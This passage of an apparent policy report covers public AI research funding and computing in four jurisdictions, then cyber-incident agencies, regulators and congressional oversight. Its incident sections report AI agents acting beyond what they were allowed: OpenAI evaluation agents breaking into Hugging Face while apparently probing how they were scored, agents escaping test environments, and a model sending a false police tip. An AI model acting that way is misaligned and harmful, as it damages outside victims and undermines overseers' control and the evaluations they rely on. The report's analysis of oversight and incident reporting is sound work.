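The Energy Department's own awards are much smaller. In July it announced $250 million in awards to 278 teams from a pot of $293 million, including $60 million over three years for the largest project, on nuclear power, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. It later awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects on subjects such as fusion and rare-earth elements, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). By November the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

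Congress has been less enthusiastic than the White House. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work across three department offices at about $467.8 million for fiscal 2027. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, more than five times the Senate's figure. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding" (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

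Award winners get access to a shared platform that provides the laboratories' data, supercomputers and AI tools. The platform also includes a gateway to commercial frontier models, so scientists do not have to negotiate their own contracts.

The department's main existing machines are Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and Perlmutter. The announced successors include Discovery at Oak Ridge, Doudna at Berkeley and Solstice, which is planned in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle and is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers from universities, companies and other countries can compete for up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora through a peer-reviewed programme called INCITE.

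In July 2025 the department also chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private developers could lease land to build AI data centres and power plants. These leases could give it more influence over large developers than its research grants do, since it can set security conditions for a site that a company needs.

### American research outside the laboratories

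The NSF's main computing programme for AI is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics time on public and company-owned computers. It has served about 900 research teams and educators since January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run the programme. The award pays for coordination, a website and user support rather than a large new computer. The NSF is also offering $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs, but expects states, universities and donors to help pay for the machines.

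NAIRR reviews proposals monthly, and its early rules set no fixed upper limit on requests, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It still lacks permanent status in law. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that a bipartisan group of senators has reintroduced a bill to change this.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a budget of more than $4 billion a year and funds risky projects through managers who stay for only a few years. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built systems to find and repair software flaws. In the final, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and fixed 43. The organisers required finalists to publish their systems as open-source software.

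The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar work for the intelligence agencies and does not publish a comparable budget. In 2019 it started TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors in AI models. This is a good use of public money because the agencies had a reason to study backdoors before many commercial customers asked about them.

### Britain's funders

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) funds most British university research, with about £38.6 billion over the four years to 2030. It also helps run the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers. The main one, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. AIRR now includes Zenith, in Cambridge, too. In 2025 ministers promised to make AIRR 20 times larger. The Business Times' *UK sets out £1.1 billion AI hardware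 plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) reports that a £750 million national AI supercomputer is due in 2030.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's nearest equivalent to DARPA. It has at least £1 billion for the same four years, and its programme directors have unusual freedom to choose projects. One programme set aside £59 million for work on AI systems that engineers could mathematically prove safe. Another has £42 million to find ways to make AI hardware far cheaper. Both are unlikely to succeed, and a company with shareholders might not fund either.

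The Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to invest in British AI companies. Its website gives its maximum investment as £10 million in one place and £20 million in another. The unit also offers startups up to 1 million hours of chip time each on a public supercomputer, and visa decisions for their recruits within one working day. In October ministers announced another £60 million for the fund, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, called the fund's money "modest by global AI investment standards".

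### One application for computer time

The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed on 17 July, offered 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip.

1. The team checks that it qualifies. Universities, companies and public bodies in the UK may apply, but an academic leader must be at least a lecturer. The project must fit one of six areas, such as fusion, medical research or materials science. AI safety is not one of them, though a safety project might qualify under "AI for scientific discovery".
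2. It requests between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours over six or 12 months. It receives no money. A company would also have to pay part of the project's costs itself.
3. Other applicants judge the proposal. Each applicant reviews up to five rival projects, from a separate pool so that its scores cannot affect its own ranking. UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the review deadline.
4. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers. Those at the top get priority, and a partly random draw can decide between projects in the top and middle tiers when there is not enough time for all of them.
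5. Officials make the final decision. They come from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which has taken over DSIT's part in the programme.

If the team won the maximum, it could run about 320 chips continuously for six months. The Commission's example in the first section implies about 1.76 × 10¹⁸ operations per H100 hour, and a GH200 contains a similar processor. The award would therefore provide

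1.4 × 10⁶ × 1.76 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With 15 trillion training tokens, that is enough for a model with

2.46 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 27 billion parameters.

The first section's example used the same number of tokens but had 400 billion parameters, so it needed about 15 times as much computing as the British model. The British model would also fall well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The smallest award, 50,000 hours, would be enough to train the Commission's example with 3.8 billion parameters. These figures don't include the computing time that any real team would need for experiments and failed runs.

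An award of 1.4 million hours would be worth $3.5 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Few university teams could afford that, but the budget would cover only five such awards. Researchers who need less can use two shorter routes, with limits of 10,000 and 20,000 GPU hours over three months, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Officials can interrupt any project on AIRR for "urgent national requirements".

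### Europe's shared machines

The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 GH200 chips. JUPITER could train the 400-billion-parameter example in about 36 days if nobody else used it, but hundreds of projects share it.

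EuroHPC had selected 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. Each combines a supercomputer with staff who help companies use it, though several machines were still on order. Startups and small companies can apply for up to 5,000 GPU hours with little paperwork, up to 50,000 through a fast route, or more through a competition. The time is free if they use it for innovation.

The planned gigafactories would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, and none is running yet. A gigafactory could train a large model, but private investors, who would have to provide most of the money, would probably want to rent out much of its capacity at market prices. That would leave less for academics.

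### China's ministry, funds and computing network

China's Ministry of Science and Technology lost much of its everyday work in a 2023 restructuring, when other ministries took over research programmes in fields such as agriculture and industrial technology. The ministry still handles national research strategy, supervises the major laboratories and works for the Communist Party's science commission. It also oversees the National Natural Science Foundation, which awards more than 30 billion yuan (about $4 billion) a year, mostly for basic research chosen through peer review.

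In China, state-backed laboratories do some of the work that companies do in the United States. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence train models and publish many of them openly. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for testing models for dangerous cyber, biological and manipulation abilities. China's filing tests mostly leave out these abilities.

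The Chinese government spends far more on chips than on this research. The third phase of its main semiconductor fund, which began in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A related fund, set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan for AI.

China's national computing network links data centres in eight regional hubs so that customers on the crowded east coast can use cheaper power further west. Officials put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaFLOPS in mid-2025, nominally equal to about 800,000 H100s. But the figure includes companies' own computers, and many of the chips are old or scattered across small centres that cannot easily work together on one training run. China has no single application for public computing time. Local governments often subsidise computing rentals instead, as Shanghai did in 2025 with 600 million yuan of vouchers covering up to 80% of a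 company's bill.

### Public and private machines in megawatts

Electrical power is a rough way to compare machines that use different chips. The gigafactory figure below is an estimate that assumes 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking.

| Computer or site | Owner | Status | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | UK, public | Running | 5 MW |
| JUPITER | EU and Germany, public | Running | 17 MW |
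| El Capitan | US, public | Running | 30 MW |
| One EU gigafactory | Public and private | Planned | 150–200 MW |
| All Energy Department supercomputers | US, public | Partly planned | 230 MW |
| xAI's first Colossus site | Private | Running | 300 MW |
| xAI's second Colossus site | Private | Running, still expanding | About 1,000 MW |

*Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the Energy Department's computing at more than 4 zettaFLOPS in low-precision arithmetic, the kind that AI uses. That total seems to include machines the department has announced but not finished, because Nvidia expects Solstice and a smaller companion to provide over half of it. Even so, one private site uses more than four times as much power as the whole group. The gap in AI computing is probably wider than the gap in power, since older government machines do less AI arithmetic per megawatt and spend much of their time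 on physics, climate or weapons simulations.

### Where public money matters most

Another few hundred million pounds or dollars would do little to change who trains the largest models. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said her agency would be "priced out" at the very highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants academics to have machines one level below that, close enough that a promising idea can move from a small test to a large one. That aim is realistic, and companies have little commercial reason to give everyone such access.

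Public money is also marginal when it joins a large private deal. In November the UK's Sovereign AI fund and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in the chip designer Fractile as part of a round worth over £500 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. If the fund kept to a £20 million limit, it supplied no more than 4% of the money. Fractile would probably have found another investor.

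Government is hardest to replace where it owns the data. Genesis researchers are to use health and genetic records from US veterans and more than 150 petabytes of NASA data. No company could recreate these collections. Agencies can decide who has access to the data and under what conditions, although the data still need a lot of cleaning before researchers can train models on them.

Public funding matters to safety research more for its independence than for its size. Frontier developers employ many safety researchers and can give them unreleased models, which universities rarely get, but a company can also stop a project that might embarrass it. Public sums have been small. In 2023 the NSF ran a $20 million safety programme with help from the charity Open Philanthropy, and UK AISI has raised part of its grant money from companies. A few million more would make a considerable difference,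 particularly if it came with access to open-weight models and enough chips to run them.

Research grants also fund the training of people whom companies and regulators hire. Agencies cannot make graduates stay in public service, and they can lose their own experts quickly. The NSF lost more than 500 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop. Losing so many staff makes it harder for the agency to choose good projects, whatever its budget.

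### Whether public computing gives independence

Ministers often defend public computing as a way to depend less on foreign companies. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in October that the country could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". A government that owns a supercomputer can let a researcher study a model's failures without asking the developer, and no cloud provider can raise the price or cancel the account.

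Governments still buy chips from the same suppliers as the large technology companies. Isambard-AI and JUPITER both use Nvidia's, and the US Energy Department buys from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. A European government that wanted to expand its computer would have to wait for chips alongside those companies and comply with American export rules. It would also have to keep paying for newer chips, because chips fall well behind the newest ones within about five years. JUPITER cost around €500 million, including several years of operation.

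Public projects can depend on developers for models as well. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits will let its scientists do more, but the companies can probably change or withdraw the models. The Genesis Mission has a similar weakness because companies supply much of its computing and model access.

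Britain plans to spend £150 million on new kinds of chip from startups and British designers, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Early orders can help a small company survive until it has other customers. The spending will not end Britain's dependence on foreign factories, because nobody in Britain can manufacture the most advanced chips. China has gone furthest towards a separate chip supply, at far greater cost, but its factories still lack ASML's best machines.

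## The agencies that handle AI cyberattacks and incidents

All four governments have agencies to tell a software maker when an AI model finds a serious flaw in its widely used software, and to get users to install a fix before an attacker exploits it. They also have police and cyber agencies to find criminals or spies who use AI in an attack and to help the victims recover. They are much less prepared for an AI agent that breaks into another organisation without anyone telling it to, because most cyber law assumes that a person is behind an attack and requires the victim to report it.

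### CISA's orders and its shrinking staff

CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, but not to private companies, the military or the intelligence services. A 2021 directive requires agencies to fix every flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. On 9 November 2026 CISA added a flaw in OpenSSH, software for logging in to computers remotely, and gave agencies three days to fix it, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The list includes only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued this year, so it also helps private companies decide what to fix first.

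The June order required CISA to issue new directives within 30 days and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. Outside the government, though, CISA mostly depends on companies wanting its advice. It has also lost staff and has no part in the president's Super Intelligence Force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in fiscal 2027, roughly 3% more than this year, with over $60 million to fill critical posts.

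In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious attacks within 72 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. The rule would apply to the company that was attacked, so it would not require a report from a developer whose AI agent attacked someone else.

### Gold Eagle, from scan to patch

The Treasury leads the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, with CISA and the Department of War. The White House announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline in the June order. A flaw is supposed to go through these steps:

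1. Agencies and companies agree who will scan which software, so that they don't all search the same code.
2. Someone who finds a flaw reports it through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
3. Software removes duplicates and helps check that the flaw is real. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.
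4. Government and industry engineers decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes, as a White House official explained in Gold (2026), *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.
5. The clearinghouse tells power companies, banks and other users about the fix.

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports of flaws, but did not say how many flaws had been reported or fixed. It also would not name the participating companies. CISA launched the software for sorting reports a month later.

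Security experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) mostly liked the last step, because the government knows which systems foreign hackers want to attack and can tell operators what to patch first. They were more doubtful about the rest. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts for a programme this large, so reports could wait for months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target". Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor wanted the government to restaff CISA instead, since Congress had given that agency the job of warning people about flaws.

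Stamos is probably right that rebuilding CISA would have been simpler than giving the Treasury a job in which it had little experience. But AI is now finding more flaws than the old arrangements could handle. Hackaday reported that Microsoft has shipped more than 5,100 security fixes this year, compared with an average of around 100 a month last year. The speed of attacks is an even harder problem. Mandiant, a security company, said in March that attackers were exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out, and a three-day deadline for installing patches offers no protection during that week.

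Gold Eagle is voluntary, and companies have private alternatives, including one from the Linux Foundation. Lawyers for a company that finds a flaw will ask who can see its report and whether anyone could sue over it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* raises the same questions. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned in July that the main federal protections for sharing such information were authorised only until 30 September 2026.

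### The FBI and the November break-ins

The FBI leads federal investigations of computer intrusions, whoever the victim is. It can obtain warrants, seize servers and trace attackers abroad, none of which CISA can do. After intruders reached part of the Treasury's financial crimes unit in November, the Treasury said it was working with the FBI, CISA and outside forensic examiners, according to The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’*.

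Hackers also breached the FBI that month, along with an unclassified system that the CIA uses. The Post Millennial, citing The New York Times, reported that investigators believe the hackers who breached the CIA system may have used ARTEX, an AI hacking tool released by a Chinese engineer. Freedom Bunker's *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026) describes a 13 November alert in which the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with little skill attack many targets at once. The developer had withdrawn the tool in October, but copies kept spreading.

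These attacks came while the government was changing its cyber leadership. According to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*, Trump fired Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, for lacking cybersecurity credentials and replaced him with Kirsten Davies, a former security chief at Unilever. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that the heads of four financial regulators told a House committee on 1 December that they were being "vigilant".

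### CAISSI's guidance on runaway agents

On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published guidance for developers that defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures. The term covers what happened last summer. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the guidance counts the agent's actions as instructed, and ordinary cybersecurity rules apply instead.

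The ten practices run from preparation to reporting. After an incident, a developer should:

- shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones
- keep the model's weights, logs and reasoning records for investigators
- have people check the important facts, with help from models of a different family
- tell everyone whose systems the agents entered, including those who were not the final target
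- confirm that the repaired controls would have caught the incident before restarting

National Law Review adds that retraining needs particular care, because a clumsy correction could teach a model to hide its behaviour instead of changing it. Once a developer has met its legal duties, it should send details of incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA.

All of this is voluntary, though a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide and may add a section on AI misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

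### Hugging Face: who was told, and when

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. It found that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. The dates below come from OpenAI's incident report, articles in Fortune and Axios, and Uuk's newsletter on the AI Act.

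| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about a break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |
| By October | The EU's AI Office sends OpenAI formal requests for information |
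| 6 November | The AI Office sends further questions |

The public knew about the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovering this, its deadline would have been 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

In the United States, the FBI could investigate the break-in as a possible computer crime, though the main hacking statute generally requires someone to have acted intentionally. CISA could help Hugging Face and warn others. CAISI and the NSA could ask OpenAI for information, but not demand it. California decided that the incident fell outside its frontier AI law. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company's business practices, but that is a slow way to deal with an attack. The Commerce Department could perhaps have restricted the model with an export order like the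 one it sent Anthropic in June, though this would have been an even more unusual use of that power. OpenAI itself decided to pause training.

### Britain's cyber centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives advice and helps victims of serious attacks in Britain. It handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. It is not a regulator, so it cannot make companies fix anything. Companies are more willing to call it for that reason, and because it does not share what they tell it in confidence with the data protection regulator without their consent. The National Crime Agency and the police investigate the attackers.

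If both companies had been British, Hugging Face would have had the clearer duties. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require larger cloud providers to tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours about any incident that substantially affects their service. Data protection law sets the same deadline for reporting a breach that puts people's personal data at risk. The commissioner could have demanded documents from Hugging Face and ordered it to improve its security. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to report that its agents had attacked another company.

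The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would shorten the first deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers. It would also cover incidents that could have caused serious disruption but did not, and let ministers direct a regulated company to act on national security grounds. Most of the bill's duties need further regulations before they take effect, and as introduced it did not cover AI developers as such.

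### Europe's response teams and product rules

Each EU member state has at least one computer security incident response team, which takes reports and helps victims. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports these teams and runs shared systems. National authorities can fine a company or order a repair, but ENISA cannot.

Under the NIS2 directive, cloud providers and other important companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If Hugging Face had been a European company, the directive would probably have covered it, and its national authority could have ordered security improvements. In practice, this would have depended on how far its country had put the directive into national law. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 member states that they had not fully done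 so.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required companies that make software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, both through a platform that ENISA runs, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties took effect two months after the July attack. They might not have applied even if they had been in force, because the act defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used. It is unclear whether an agent that escaped from a test counts as a malicious actor when its developer meant no harm.

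As for OpenAI, the AI Act's incident duties might have applied, but lawyers disagree about how far they reach into testing.

### China's police, response centre and flaw reports

China's national response centre, CNCERT/CC, works under the CAC and collects reports of attacks. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have had four. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people.

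A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have had to report within hours if the damage was large enough. The rules are less clear about a company in OpenAI's position, since they mainly concern attacks on an operator's own systems. This gap would matter less in China than elsewhere, because police under the Ministry of Public Security could enter the developer's offices, demand its records and order it to correct security failings. The CAC could also put pressure on the company through any chatbot it had filed.

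China has the strictest rules of the four on disclosing software flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had to report any flaw they learn of in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Outside researchers need not report what they find, but they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, to the American foundation behind it. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

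The main worry abroad is that hackers at the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, could use these reports to exploit flaws before the makers fix them. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, Atlantic Council, 2023) traced how the reports can reach the ministry, which also runs one of the country's vulnerability databases. The NSA, which the Treasury consults on Gold Eagle, has a similar incentive to exploit unfixed flaws. But American companies can keep their findings from Gold Eagle, while Chinese law requires companies to report theirs.

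### Incidents during training and testing

The table shows how the main reporting rules apply to an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face, and to one that escapes its test environment but stays within the developer's network.

| Rule | Who reports | Break-in at another company | Escape inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US critical infrastructure law | Victim | If the victim is covered | No |
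| California and New York frontier laws | Developer | Rarely, without injury or catastrophic harm | Rarely |
| CAISSI guidance (voluntary) | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| UK network regulations | Victim | If it substantially affects the service | No |
| EU NIS2 directive | Victim | If significant | Only if it disrupts a covered service |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Disputed | Probably not |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Product maker | If a "malicious actor" exploited a flaw | No |
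| Chinese incident rules | Victim | If serious enough | Probably not |

Only the voluntary guidance clearly covers both cases. Developers have sometimes been slow to tell victims on their own. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents got into a government health portal, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outsider. It was written by an executive at Mitiga, which sells security services, but the delays it lists are specific enough to check.

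Developers can reasonably argue against having to report everything. Agents often misbehave in tests designed to make them do so, and a small agency could not read a report on each case. Engineers may also be franker about near-misses if they don't expect a regulator to punish them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates continuous sharing, which helps everyone learn, from formal reports to a government body.

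Based on that distinction, a workable rule could keep reporting voluntary for near-misses inside a company but require a developer to tell the victim and a government agency within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect that its agent had entered someone else's system. The rule should apply during training and testing, whether or not the intrusion causes injury. It would also need to require developers to monitor their agents, since Google took about four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar.

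## Prosecutors, general regulators and legislatures

No AI-specific federal law requires an American developer to report that its AI agents broke into another company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still demand records of the break-in, because it enforces consumer-protection law against most businesses.

### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry had been under way for months, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long.

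The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It plans to send demands to other AI organisations later and to make top executives testify about their products. These details come from *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), which relied on one unnamed person for the contents of the demands. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but would not say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

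The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Deception is probably easier to prove against a developer, since investigators can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with its incident logs. That would explain the interest in marketing materials.

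An unfairness case over the Hugging Face attack would be harder, because the agency would have to show that the break-in substantially injured Hugging Face or its users. It does have precedents in its cases against companies that failed to protect consumers' data, which The News mentions in *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The article also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that ends in a real hack.

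From here an investigation normally goes as follows:

1. The company hands over documents, answers written questions and sends witnesses to testify under oath. It can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw a demand. If it simply refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.
2. The staff recommend closing the case, settling it or suing.
3. The commissioners vote.
4. A settlement usually becomes an order that lasts 20 years. In data-security cases these orders often require regular outside assessments.
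5. If the company breaks the order, it can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, so the order matters more than any immediate penalty. An order against OpenAI or Anthropic could legally require the outside auditing that both promised in the White House accord. But the FTC has not said whether it has found any violation, and cases like this often take years.

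Section 6(b) of the act also lets the FTC compel companies to supply information for broad studies that are not tied to a law-enforcement case, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* explains. The FTC used this power in 2024 to examine partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, sending orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It could use the same power to ask every frontier developer about escapes during testing, including developers it does not suspect of wrongdoing.

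The commission's independence from the White House is in doubt. The law provides for five commissioners, no more than three from one party, but only two seats are filled, both by Republicans. Trump dismissed the two Democrats in 2025. At a Senate hearing in early December, his nominee for a third seat, Chris Mufarrige, hinted that the agency was also looking into Google's AI features in schools, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, which in October announced what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to report and repair incidents immediately. The force has no power to enforce the mandate, but Ferguson's commission can issue subpoenas. No public evidence shows that politics drove the investigation, and its targets include companies on both good and bad terms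 with the administration.

### State lawsuits and company law

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their own consumer laws on the day the FTC sent its demands, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. States can sue without waiting for the FTC, and many state consumer laws allow penalties for a first violation.

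The attorneys general of Delaware and California have had an unusual kind of influence over OpenAI because they supervise charities in their states. OpenAI began as a nonprofit registered in Delaware and based in California, so it needed both officials not to object when it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose). In October 2025 they agreed not to object, on conditions. The new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release.

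No federal agency has negotiated terms as strong with a developer. However, the committee consists of OpenAI's own directors. The attorneys general could bargain only because charitable assets were involved, so they would not have similar leverage over a developer that had always been a for-profit company.

### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, which the department announced on 5 November. The task force organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps different offices from investigating the same conduct, recommends priorities, writes guidance for prosecutors and comments on proposed laws. Its targets include foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud.

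Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss co-chair the task force, according to ExecutiveGov. The FBI, the Solicitor General's office and a committee of US attorneys send representatives, as do the department's antitrust, civil, criminal, fraud and national security divisions. The task force also took over the staff and open matters of an earlier AI task force, which then-Attorney General Pam Bondi announced in January to challenge state AI laws. It therefore coordinates both the prosecution of AI crimes and the department's lawsuits against states that regulate AI.

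When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this if waiting would endanger the public or evidence. National Law Review notes that the memorandum does not appear to create a separate approval step, but expects the notices to slow cases and give defence lawyers another office to lobby. The extra chance to lobby could matter more for a large developer, whose lawyers could take a dispute with a local prosecutor to officials who also advise on keeping regulation light.

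On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Prosecutors consider these programmes when deciding whether to charge a company, what penalty to seek and whether to impose an outside monitor. Weiss said companies should limit what AI agents are authorised to do, monitor their effects in real time and "welcome independent testing". A developer can ignore this advice without breaking the law, but might be treated more harshly if it later came under criminal investigation.

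The guidance applies only once prosecutors have identified a possible crime, and the main hacking statute generally requires intent. The department is therefore better placed to prosecute people who misuse or steal AI than developers whose agents misbehave. In January 2026, for instance, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China.

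### What Congress can compel

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject Congress could legislate on. A company cannot withhold a document merely because it contains trade secrets, and a committee can publish much of what it receives. If a witness defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena against a private company.

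The majority party controls these subpoenas, so the November elections will matter from the first week of January even if no AI bill passes. Senator Ed Markey wrote on election night that "they are going to need to plant new forests" for the subpoenas, Lau and colleagues reported. Democrats have promised to investigate chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Their Senate majority will also let them reject nominees, including those for the FTC and the senior posts that oversee export controls.

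It is less clear who will lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special AI committee as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint AI committee with the House. Without a special or joint committee, a developer could be called before separate committees on commerce, intelligence, homeland security and science over a single incident. A new bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to give Congress quick assessments when AI systems malfunction, but it cannot issue subpoenas.

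### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

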